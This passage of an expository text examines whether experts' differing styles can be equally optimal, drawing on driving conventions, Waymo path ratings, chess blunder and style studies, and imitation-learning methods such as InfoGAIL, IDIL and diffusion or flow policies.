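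Some driving styles seem to go with more crashes. Sagberg and colleagues cite clear evidence that drivers differ in crash risk and that these differences are fairly stable over time. They also describe a 1949 study of taxi drivers by Tillmann and Hobbs. Drivers with many accidents were easily distracted and annoyed, honked a lot, and raced other cars away from traffic lights. Those with few accidents were courteous and expected other drivers to make mistakes. Distraction sounds like an error, while racing may reflect what the driver enjoys, so error and preference are both plausible explanations. Camera studies of a small group in the 1950s suggested that safe drivers act more consistently when the same situation recurs, and this kind of consistency raises the score on Weiss and Shanteau's index.

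### When the best action depends on other drivers

British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, but not because they differ in values or skill. Suppose that meeting an oncoming car safely is worth 1 and a head-on collision is worth −100:

| | Others keep left | Others keep right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1 | −100 |
| You keep right | −100 | 1 |

A driver should keep right if most other drivers do. Once everyone keeps right, nobody can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, and everyone keeping left is an equally good one. When Sweden switched from left to right in September 1967, the best side changed overnight for every driver, although their cars, skills and values stayed the same.

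A government has two optimal policies, since it can have everyone drive on the left or everyone drive on the right, but each driver has only one once the others follow the rule. In a Markov decision process for a single driver, the other drivers are part of the environment, so their habits affect the transition probabilities. British and French drivers are therefore solving different problems. A machine can learn from both if it knows which country it is in. Otherwise, it might learn to keep left half of the time, which is dangerous in either country.

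Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, tested how well driving skill transfers between such conventions. They trained a model on videos from Japan, where people drive on the left, and tested it on American scenes. It scored 7.74 on a scale of driving quality from 4 to 10, while a model trained on American driving scored 7.95. The loss is surprisingly small, but the model only had to predict the next five seconds for a car already on the road, so it probably seldom had to choose a side.

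Conventions can also differ in quality. When a lane closes ahead, drivers can merge early, or they can use both lanes until the end and then take turns. Suppose that early mergers refuse to let latecomers in, and that a driver's pay-offs are:

| | Others merge early | Others take turns at the end |
|---|---|---|
| You merge early | 2 | 1 |
| You merge at the end | 0 | 3 |

When a lane ends, drivers either merge early or take turns at the end, depending on local custom. Both customs are stable because a driver's single best choice is to follow the local one. Everybody would be better off taking turns at the end, as German traffic law requires, but where people consider this rude, a driver who switches alone gets stuck. Competent local drivers can therefore all agree on a custom that is worse than another, and a machine that learns only from them would have no evidence of the better one.

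Sagberg and colleagues list local and national norms among the influences on driving style. But other people's expectations are unlikely to explain much of the variation in Person2Drive, where everyone drove the same routes among computer-controlled cars. At most, drivers may have brought habits from different places.

### How people drive and how they want a car to drive

Even a perfect record of someone's driving might not show how they want an autonomous car to drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode as passengers in four simulated cars. One reproduced their own driving, one drove aggressively, one defensively, and one copied another participant. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students wouldn't recognise their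 own driving.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% of them preferred the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67% failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

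This was a small study, and the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In one task, the students on average chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own. They also had only four cars to choose from, in a simulator that doesn't move. The correlation of 0.86 is ambiguous, because the students may have wanted a car that drove as they believed they did, or they may have liked one of the cars and assumed that it drove like them.

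Still, the study casts doubt on the idea that a demonstration shows what the driver prefers. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators act optimally by their own standards, but 9 of the 15 students preferred another policy to their own on at least one task. They may have driven worse than they meant to, so that their demonstrations contained errors. Or they may have wanted different things as passengers. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control. If the students' preferences changed in this way, their demonstrations could be optimal for when they drive themselves but the wrong target for a car that drives them.

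Asking people to describe what they want may not help either, since someone who asks for "my own style" could get a car that is too aggressive for them. Letting them compare rides seems better. In a test by Dong and colleagues with 50 participants, most preferred a model adapted to an individual driver over the original model (76% on one route and 72% on another). This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because participants weren't offered a more defensive car. The adapted model also had a much higher driving score (70 compared with 58), so participants may have just preferred better driving.

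### Rating several possible paths

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, includes ratings of several possible paths for the same situation instead of treating the recorded path as the only correct answer. It contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. For a critical moment in a recording, a model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces these to about a dozen varied ones. Trained raters choose three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

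A driving model gets a path's full score if it stays close enough to that path. At higher speeds, it has to be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Beyond these limits the score falls quickly, so a model that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds gets 6.3. The model gets the highest of its scores from the three paths, and never less than 4. If the raters thought that passing an obstacle on either side was fine, the model can score well by passing on the left even though the recorded car passed on the right.

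The recorded driving doesn't get full marks by this standard. Rowe and colleagues report that it averages 8.13 and that one of their models reached 8.12. Some of the recordings come from Waymo's autonomous cars, so the average doesn't measure only human drivers. A recorded path can also lose points because it wasn't close to any of the three paths the raters chose.

How closely a model's path follows the recorded one is only a rough guide to its rating. Xu and colleagues found just a mild relationship between the two across 19 models. *FROST-Drive* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to get good ratings. It came third in Waymo's public competition, scoring 7.86 to the leader's 8.04, but its paths were on average 35% farther from the recorded ones than the leader's.

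Compared with a single demonstration, this is better evidence that a driver could reasonably have done something else. But it doesn't show how often several paths are equally good, because the raters deliberately looked for different kinds of behaviour, and many of their second and third choices scored poorly. The scores also depend on Waymo's deduction rule. Raters deduct as much for one safety problem as for two instances of unnecessary braking or inefficiency, unless they decide to deduct more. Two paths that tie under this rule may not be equally good for a passenger who gets carsick, or for a cyclist beside the car.

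## Do the strongest game players still have personal styles?

Whether two of Waymo's paths tie depends on how many points the raters deduct for unnecessary braking. Chess avoids this problem because its rules define a win, a draw and a loss. For some positions, computers have worked out which of these results each move leads to if both players then play perfectly. When two experts choose different moves in such a position, we can look up whether the moves were equally good.

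### One value, many strategies

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem* for all such games with a finite number of strategies. Let $M$ be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose among their strategies. Then

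$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\, p^{\top}Mq \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p}\, p^{\top}Mq \;=\; v$$

The first player can guarantee an average of at least $v$ whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can stop the first player from getting more. A strategy is optimal if it gives its player this guarantee. The value $v$ is unique, but several strategies may achieve it. Any optimal strategy for one player gives $v$ against any optimal strategy for the other. Driving is different, because keeping left or keeping right works only if other drivers keep to the same side.

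In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the only optimal strategy is to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. This strategy earns an average of 0 against any opponent. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other options a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points per round to someone who always plays paper.

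Two optimal players will therefore make different choices in two-thirds of rounds, even though they follow the same policy. A single player's choices in any two rounds will also differ two-thirds of the time, whereas a doctor who answered the same question so inconsistently would seem careless. So varied actions don't always mean that a task has several optimal policies.

Chess players take turns and can see the whole board, so they never need to randomise to play optimally. If two perfect players chose different moves in the same position, that position would have at least two optimal moves.

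### Checking moves against perfect play

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but computers have solved endings with only a few pieces left. A program starts from finished positions, such as checkmates, and works backwards to find the result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The resulting database is called a tablebase.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to judge moves in chess positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could get with perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. The positions came from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Excluding lost positions, where no move can worsen the result,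 left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 tournament moves.

The share of legal moves that were blunders, written $\beta$, was a good guide to how often players went wrong. The researchers approximated the relationship with a simple formula:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

Here $c$ is how many times likelier a player is to choose any particular sound move than any particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate blunder rates:

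| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The tournament players were much better, but in the most dangerous positions they still blundered about once every 12 moves. The position often mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. In a sample of amateur moves where half were blunders, Anderson and colleagues could predict the blunders with 75% accuracy from features of the position and 55% accuracy from the players' ratings. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

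A grandmaster's rating reflects average performance, so it isn't enough to show that a particular move was optimal. The study by Anderson and colleagues covers only simple endings, though, and most of a player's decisions come earlier in the game. Chess engines can evaluate those earlier positions, but an engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, so the researchers didn't use engine scores to decide what counted as an error.

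In many of the positions studied, only one move preserved the result, so two players who chose differently couldn't both be right. In many others, only one move was a blunder. If such a position has 20 legal moves, the other 19 preserve the result, and players can choose among them according to taste.

But a player can't always keep making such choices. In a winning position, moving a rook back and forth may preserve the theoretical win at every step without ever winning the game. The robot on the four-square grid had the same problem when it kept stepping back from the goal.

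### Spinning tops

Styles can also affect who wins. Suppose an attacking player usually beats a cautious one, the cautious player usually beats a counterattacker, and the counterattacker usually beats the attacker. Then none of the three is the best overall. Game theorists call this a *cycle*, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that in the games people enjoy, middling strategies form many cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while the best and worst strategies form few. If height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top. If so, results at the highest level should depend mostly on skill and less on style.

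They measured this shape with a method called *Nash clustering*. It finds an optimal mixture of all the strategies, puts every strategy with a positive probability into the first cluster, and removes them. It then repeats the process with the rest until none are left. Suppose we add two strategies to rock-paper-scissors, a "master" that beats everything else and a "novice" that loses to everything else. The first cluster contains only the master, the second rock, paper and scissors, and the third only the novice. The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a small spinning top.

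Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that many games contain enormously long cycles. In their proof, players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves. Each player then looks up the opponent in a table and deliberately wins or loses accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a huge cycle. In Go, the players can send at least 1,000 bits, so there is a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No human plays like this, so we can infer little from the proof about the styles of real players.

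The researchers looked for the spinning-top shape in nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where making a line loses, Connect Four, small versions of Hex, Go and Quoridor (counting two board sizes each for Go and Quoridor), and StarCraft II. For every game except StarCraft II, they created about 1,000 computer players that differed in how far ahead they searched, including some that tried to lose. All nine games showed the shape.

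In some games that theorists invented, better players did not become more alike, so the pattern isn't a general law. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The clusters kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to keep troop placements unpredictable.

The main weakness of these tests is the sample. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies, so 1,000 computer players cover only a tiny fraction of them. The way the researchers built the sample may also have reduced the variety among the strongest players. Many of the players searched a fixed number of moves ahead and moved at random if they couldn't see the end of the game. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a player that searches nine moves ahead never needs to move at random. Fifty copies of that player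 with different random seeds would presumably play identically, and the researchers removed duplicates.

The StarCraft sample was 900 players from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar program. Many of them had trained to beat earlier ones, so the first players lost to almost all the others. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft.

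Human games are better evidence. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed a sample of the more than one billion online chess games they had collected. They also found a spinning top, with the most cycling at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But Sanjaya and colleagues used only the results and the players' ratings, so we can't tell which openings or habits produced the cycles.

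A lack of cycles doesn't show a lack of style, either. Ten grandmasters who always drew against each other would form no cycles, but each could still have a different style. We would have to look at their moves to find out.

### Recognising players from their moves

Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, said that he had no style. His rival Garry Kasparov replied that having no style was Karpov's style, because he accepted only positions without risk or doubt.

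McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* whether a computer could recognise players from their moves. They trained a neural network to turn each game into a list of numbers, so that games by the same person ended up close together. To identify an unknown player, the program averaged the numbers from 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest match among thousands of known players. It was right 98% of the time.

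Those players were amateurs, and many could be recognised from the openings they had memorised. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the program's accuracy fell to 85% when it saw only the moves from the fifteenth onwards. For high-ranking players, under the same condition, it was 31%. An accuracy of 31% is still about 700 times better than guessing among the 2,264 candidates, so strong players do have recognisable habits.

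The fall from 85% to 31% suggests that these habits become less distinctive as players improve. However, the program was trained on amateurs, and its training data included none of the high-ranking players it was tested on. A version trained only on high-ranking players did no better, at 27%, but it had far fewer players to learn from. That probably lowered its accuracy, since a version trained on just 400 amateurs identified only 20% of them.

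Players can also be recognisable by habits that weaken their play, such as making the same mistake in every rook ending. Amateurs may be easier to identify than stronger players partly because there are many more ways to play badly than to play well.

Frisoni and colleagues also surveyed 50 people about style, mostly at a university tournament in Bologna in 2025. Ninety-two percent said that playing styles exist, and 61% agreed that even a modern elite grandmaster has a dominant one. But when the respondents tried to label ten leading grandmasters as attacking, positional, defensive or creative, they largely agreed about only four.

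In the same survey, 70% agreed that style would lose its meaning if someone solved chess, but this doesn't follow. Tic-tac-toe is solved, and all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect player can still have a favourite square. Solving chess would show which preferences lead to worse results against perfect play, and many might not.

### Models of individual champions

The same researchers started with a small language model that had learned to predict moves from ordinary online games. They trained ten copies of it, each on the games of one of the ten grandmasters, who included Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. If grandmasters have personal styles, each model should be best at predicting its own grandmaster's moves.

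On average, a model predicted its own grandmaster's moves slightly more accurately than the other nine models did (48.3% compared with 46.6%). The player's own model was more accurate for nine of the ten players. The exception was Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, for whom the researchers had the fewest games. The models were also more confident about their own grandmaster's moves in all phases of the game, especially the opening.

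Frisoni and colleagues then combined the five strongest models into a "mixture of masters", where an added component learned which two models to rely on at each step. Against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, the mixture scored 69%, the best single model 66%, and the model they all started from 54%.

Chess models can outplay everyone they learned from, so a gain in strength doesn't have to come from style. To test whether style contributed, the researchers built three more mixtures from the same grandmasters' games, but divided the games among the models at random. These mixtures were weaker and relied less on specialisation. Their two highest-weighted models received at least half of the total weight only about 20% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the mixture of masters. So sorting the games by player did provide useful information.

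It is less clear whether this applies to grandmasters. The opponents were weak versions of Stockfish, and a model lost if it made an illegal move. The individual models avoided illegal moves in only about 78 to 87% of their games. The experiment shows that personal styles helped small, error-prone models, but players who rarely make mistakes might gain much less from combining styles.

Predicting single moves may also be a poor way to measure style, since a player may choose differently the next time they face the same position. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, modelled 16 leading players of the twentieth century. Adapting their model to each player raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They then compared the distribution of each player's moves, using a measure where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Two sets of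 games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while games by different players differed by at least 0.101, so this measure distinguished every player from all the others.

Some of those differences reflect when the players were active, because players from the same period tended to resemble each other. There is also reason to doubt the measure. When the researchers made their model search ahead before moving, its accuracy fell to 26.3%, but its distribution of moves became closer to the real players'. They acknowledge that the search may only have smoothed out the distribution, without making the model play more like a particular champion.

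### Does style still affect the result?

A player's style could affect the moves on the board a lot but who wins only a little. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Hanna trained models of eight elite players using only their games against players outside the group, then had the models play each other. The 1,609 real games between the eight players served as the test.

One of Hanna's methods adjusted how much each model favoured particular moves. This brought the models' choice of openings closer to the real players', reducing the distance between them from 0.55 to 0.44, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight models to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. But the method did not improve the match with the real wins, draws and losses, where the correct assignment ranked 8,096th.

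Another method matched the results slightly better, with the correct assignment ranked 143rd. This may reflect strength more than style, because the method replaced the rating the model normally receives with a set of numbers learned for each player. Each pair of players had also met only 25 to 131 times, so all these comparisons are noisy. Still, the models captured much more about which openings two players would choose than about who would win.

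Different styles can affect results even among players far stronger than any human. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) turned DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero into a team of players with different styles and a way of choosing between their ideas. The players specialised in different openings, and the team gained 50 rating points over the original, equivalent to scoring about 57% against it. The team could improve on the original AlphaZero only because the original made mistakes, which left room for specialists who were better in particular positions, so this isn't a case of several optimal policies. Zahavy and colleagues also trained the players to be different, so the experiment doesn't show that such strong players would develop different styles by themselves.

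Style can also help a player exploit an opponent's mistakes. Suppose two moves both lead to a draw with perfect play, but one leaves the opponent in a position where 90% of the legal moves lose. Anderson and colleagues mention such choices, which chess researchers call *speculative play*, but they leave them out of their definition of a blunder. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and the player always punishes a mistake, we can use their formula to estimate that the difficult position is worth about 0.69 against an amateur but only 0.54 against a top tournament player, who usually finds the right move.

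Players near the top keep their styles, but those styles matter less to results. This may be because strong opponents make fewer mistakes, so players gain less by choosing the positions those opponents find most difficult. Preferences among moves that lead to the same result can survive at any level. Elite players' choice of openings may largely reflect such preferences, although nobody can be sure until someone solves chess.

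Whether two such moves are equally good depends on the goal. If the goal is to preserve a draw against perfect play, both are optimal. If it is to score as many points as possible against Carlsen, one may be better, while the other may be better against Nakamura.

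## How do machines imitate experts who act differently?

Frisoni and colleagues modelled ten chess grandmasters by training a separate copy of their program on each player's games. Robots and cars more often learn from one pool of recordings by many people. If those people act differently, a machine that fits the whole pool can do something that none of them would.

Suppose a car meets an obstacle in the middle of its path. Half of the demonstrators steer to −1, which takes them past it on the left, and half steer to +1, which takes them past it on the right. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. A common way to train on such data is least squares, which looks for the output $\hat a$ with the smallest average squared distance from the recorded actions:

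$$\tfrac12(\hat a+1)^2+\tfrac12(\hat a-1)^2=\hat a^2+1$$

Suppose half of the expert drivers steer left around an obstacle, recorded as -1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A model trained to choose one steering value that minimizes the average squared error will choose 0, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. Copying either group perfectly would double the error, from 1 to 2. More recordings from the same drivers would only make the estimate of 0 more precise. If 70% of them went right, the average steering value would be 0.4, and the car would still crash.

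Researchers call this failure "mode averaging", and they call a distribution with separate peaks "multimodal". The failure comes from fitting a single number, or a single bell curve, to actions that form two groups. The best-fitting bell curve here has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 38% of the actions drawn from it hit the obstacle. Behaviour cloning can avoid this failure. If the car had only two buttons, "left" and "right", the same data would teach it to press each button half the time.

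Averaging can help when all the demonstrators aim for the same gap and miss it slightly on one side or the other, because their average will probably be better than most of their individual attempts. Least squares suits errors scattered around one good action but fails when there are two separate good actions. So anyone who chooses a training method is assuming something about why the experts differ.

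### Adding a hidden variable

One remedy is to give the policy an extra input $z$ that stands for the way of acting:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z p(z)\,\pi(a\mid s,z)$$

In the obstacle example, $z$ has two equally likely values, and the policy steers left for one and right for the other. The program picks a value at the start of each run and keeps it, so the car doesn't switch sides halfway. The program is supposed to find the two groups without anyone labeling the recordings.

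But nothing in this formula prevents a neural network from learning to ignore $z$ and acting the same way for every value. Two papers from 2017 solved this problem in nearly the same way. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The policy acts in a simulator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the experts'. The policy earns a reward for actions that the discriminator mistakes for an expert's.

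Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, added a third network, $Q$, which estimates $z$ from what the policy does. The policy earns a bonus when $Q$ is right:

$$\text{bonus} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 Q(z\mid s,a)\big]+H(z)$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about $z$ before anyone sees the policy act, which is 1 bit for two equally likely values. If the policy acts the same way for both values, the best $Q$ can do is give each a probability of 50%. The first term is then −1 and the bonus is 0. If the policy passes on the left for one value and on the right for the other, $Q$ can give the correct value a probability of 100%, and the bonus is then 1. The bonus never exceeds the mutual information between $z$ and the behaviour, which measures how much one can learn about $z$ by watching the policy.

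Li and colleagues tried this in a racing simulator, with 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car on the left or the right. When they used $Q$ to sort individual moments from these recordings by side, it was right 81.9% of the time without using any labels, compared with 55.4% for a simple clustering method and 90.8% for a neural network classifier. Plain GAIL didn't separate the two manoeuvres, and its car overtook on the right and then suddenly swung to the left. The researchers think this is because the discriminator scores single moments, so each part of the manoeuvre could look like human driving even though the whole could not.

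In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues began with demonstrations from experts who pursue different goals. They wanted a policy whose actions are hard to predict in general but easy to predict once one knows the intention behind them, which led them to the same kind of bonus. In tests with two and four targets, a simulated arm trained with the bonus learned to reach every target, depending on its intention. Without the bonus, it reached only one of the two targets and two of the four. When the demonstrations mixed running forwards, running backwards and jumping, a simulated two-legged robot trained without the bonus jumped whatever its intention was.

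In these successful cases, the researchers set the number of intentions in advance to match the number of targets. They also tried a continuous intention variable, which doesn't require setting a number, but the method then found only two of the four targets.

The bonus can create differences that the experts never showed. Hausman and colleagues gave the arm a single target and demonstrations that all reached it in the same way, but they allowed two intentions. They also thinned out the demonstrations to make separate intentions easier to learn. The policy learned two different routes to the target, one for each intention. This could be useful in a robot, but it means that two styles in a trained policy aren't good evidence that the demonstrators had two.

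### Intentions that change during a task

A hidden variable that stays the same throughout a run suits overtaking, but in longer tasks people change what they are trying to do. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) gives the example of visiting several landmarks in any order. Five landmarks can be visited in 120 orders, so a fixed variable might need 120 values. If the variable instead represents the landmark a person is heading for and changes on arrival, five values are enough.

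IDIL therefore learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,x)$ for someone with intent $x$, and a rule $\zeta(x'\mid s,x)$ that gives the probability of switching to intent $x'$. It starts without labelled intents or a correct policy and rule, though having either would make the other easy to infer. So it begins with a rough policy and rule, and uses them to infer the most likely sequence of intents behind each recording. It then adjusts the policy and rule to fit those intents, and repeats both steps.

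With five landmarks, the demonstrators earned an average reward of 40.1, while IDIL earned 27.9 and a leading method that doesn't use intents earned −10.9. When the researchers labelled the intents in a fifth of the recordings, IDIL identified the current intent 83% of the time.

This test favoured IDIL because the demonstrators were computer programs that chose a landmark and headed for it, which matches the model's assumptions. IDIL also needs a complete list of possible intents in advance. In a box-moving task with recordings of real people, the method without intents did about as well as IDIL.

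The state in the landmark task is also incomplete, because it includes the demonstrator's position but not which landmarks they have already visited. Two demonstrators at the same spot might head in opposite directions because each has a different landmark left to visit. IDIL treats this as a difference in intent, but it is partly a difference in their situations.

### When we know who made each recording

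The records often show who acted, so the program doesn't have to guess the style. A *style-conditioned* policy takes the person's identity as an input. This can be a simple label, such as "physician 2", or an embedding, which is a short list of numbers that the program learns for each person, as in one of Hanna's chess models. People who act alike can end up with similar embeddings. A newcomer may then need only a few recordings, since the program has to learn only that person's numbers.

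*PSA-Net* (Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) used labels for a task in radiotherapy. After surgeons remove a cancerous prostate, some patients need radiation to the area where it was. A physician outlines the target on a scan, but the tumour is gone, so the outline must cover places where invisible cancer cells might remain. Guidelines leave physicians considerable room for judgement.

The researchers had outlines for 373 patients of four physicians who worked at one hospital and used the same guideline. A program given a scan and its outline identified the physician 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from differences between the physicians' patients. The "styles" may also belong to teams rather than individual physicians, because trainees usually drew the outlines and the supervising physician corrected them. Still, the outlines clearly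 differed in some systematic way.

PSA-Net has one shared part, the encoder, which processes the scan, and a separate decoder for each physician, which draws the outline. Every patient helps to train the encoder, but only the treating physician's patients help to train that physician's decoder. Another decoder learns from everyone and draws a general outline. The researchers measured overlap with the physician's real outline using the Dice score, which is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

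| Physician | One model for everyone | Separate model per physician | PSA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| 3 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 87.7 |

Separate models did worst, presumably because each had too few patients to learn from. PSA-Net did best for all four physicians, although its advantage over the single model was tiny for physician 3 and large only for physician 4.

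An earlier version of the program had a decoder for each physician, but the decoders drew outlines that looked much alike. Balagopal and colleagues fixed this by also scoring each outline on its shape and on how far it overlapped the bladder and rectum. The change made the outlines visibly different from one another but barely improved the model's accuracy, so good average accuracy is not enough to show that a model has captured individual styles.

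Styles also differed between hospitals. At the Mayo Clinic, where physicians used the same guideline but drew smaller targets, a model from the first hospital had a Dice score of only about 70. Adding a decoder trained on one Mayo physician's patients raised the score to 87.7. The researchers report that outlines acceptable at the first hospital were unacceptable at Mayo. Two different outlines can't both be the best for the same patient unless the difference between them doesn't matter, and a Dice score doesn't measure whether it matters.

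### Diffusion and flow policies

Many recent robots use policies that can represent several alternatives without a list of styles. The two main kinds are *diffusion* and *flow* policies. Both start from random noise and gradually turn it into an action, so different noise can lead to different actions.

To train a flow policy, the program takes a recorded action $a$, a random number $\epsilon$ from a bell curve, and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

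$$x = t\,a+(1-t)\,\epsilon$$

The network takes the mixture, the time and the situation as input and learns to predict $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

The network still learns by least squares, so it still predicts averages. But each average covers only the actions that could plausibly have produced the mixture it sees. In the obstacle example, a perfectly trained network's best guess about the recorded action would be

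$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid x,t]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. At $t=0$ the guess is 0 for every $x$, just as in ordinary least squares. At $t=0.5$ it is 0.46 for a mixture of 0.25, and by $t=0.8$ it is almost exactly 1 for the same mixture. Noise that starts above zero therefore ends at +1, and noise that starts below zero ends at −1. The car passes the obstacle on each side half of the time and never hits it.

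Flow policies sometimes imitate experts who act differently. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) trained one to move through a two-dimensional course with four passages. In 100 runs, it used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. A policy without random noise either settled on one route or got stuck near an obstacle.

### Do these policies keep the alternatives?

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with least-squares policies in *Much Ado About Noising*, using the same network designs for both on 28 standard tests of robot learning. To check whether the flow policies had learned separate alternatives, they examined moments in three tasks when a robot could reasonably do different things. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When the robot is on the block's axis of symmetry, going left is as good as going right, but the sampled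 actions all went to one side. In the other two tasks, which involve a kitchen and hanging up a tool, the actions also formed a single cluster.

The researchers then replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the average should have pointed down the middle and failed. The scores barely changed:

| Task | Sampled action | Average of 64 samples |
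|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

This second test is weak evidence by itself. A robot may face a real choice at only a few moments in a run, and averaging does little harm at the others. The samples from the ambiguous moments are more convincing, because the researchers picked those moments to give alternatives the best chance of appearing.

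Pan and colleagues suggest that the policies lack alternatives because the data are sparse. A robot's observations contain many numbers, and it learns from relatively few demonstrations, so two people almost never do different things in the same recorded situation. Suppose one demonstrator goes left with the block at 10.1 centimetres and another goes right with it at 10.2. A network can fit both by learning a single action for each position.

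A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation can still vary across runs, so this variety doesn't show that a policy has more than one option in any particular situation. In the kitchen task, least-squares policies, which are deterministic in this way, completed the steps in about as many different orders as flow policies did, because small differences between situations led them down different paths.

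Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used Push-T, starting with the block turned 180 degrees from its target so that the robot could turn it clockwise or counterclockwise. They paired each demonstration in every training batch with its mirror image to balance the two directions exactly. They then trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random starting conditions, and ran each one 50 times.

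Each of the ten policies collapsed to turning the block mostly in one direction. On average, a policy used its more common direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other. Some mostly turned the block clockwise and others counterclockwise, so neither direction was easier. Accidents of training determined each policy's direction. A policy that always turns the block clockwise is therefore no evidence that clockwise is better, or even that more of the demonstrators preferred it.

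The failure comes from how the network learns, because the mathematical method itself can preserve both directions. When Zhang and colleagues used the demonstrations directly to calculate the ideal way to remove noise, the method produced both directions about equally often. The trained networks hardly responded to the part of the noise that should have decided the direction. Where the two directions begin to separate, their response was 5.6% of the ideal. In the obstacle example, this would be like learning a nearly flat line instead of the S-shaped curve, so a slight accidental tilt could send every sample to the same side.

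Ordinary training pairs noise with actions at random, so noise from any region can be paired with an action in either direction. The new method matches the actions in each batch with nearby noise, so each direction tends to get its own region of noise. This raised the share of the less common direction in Push-T from 2.4% to 35%, without labels or a new network design.

The flow policy of Jia and colleagues kept all four passages when so many others collapsed, but its course was a much simpler problem. The length of training may also explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that their policies lost more variety as training continued. Jia and colleagues saw a flow policy on a real robot drift towards one option after too much training or too few demonstrations. A policy's variety can therefore depend on when the engineers stopped training, even with the same demonstrators and recordings.

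### One recorded action per situation

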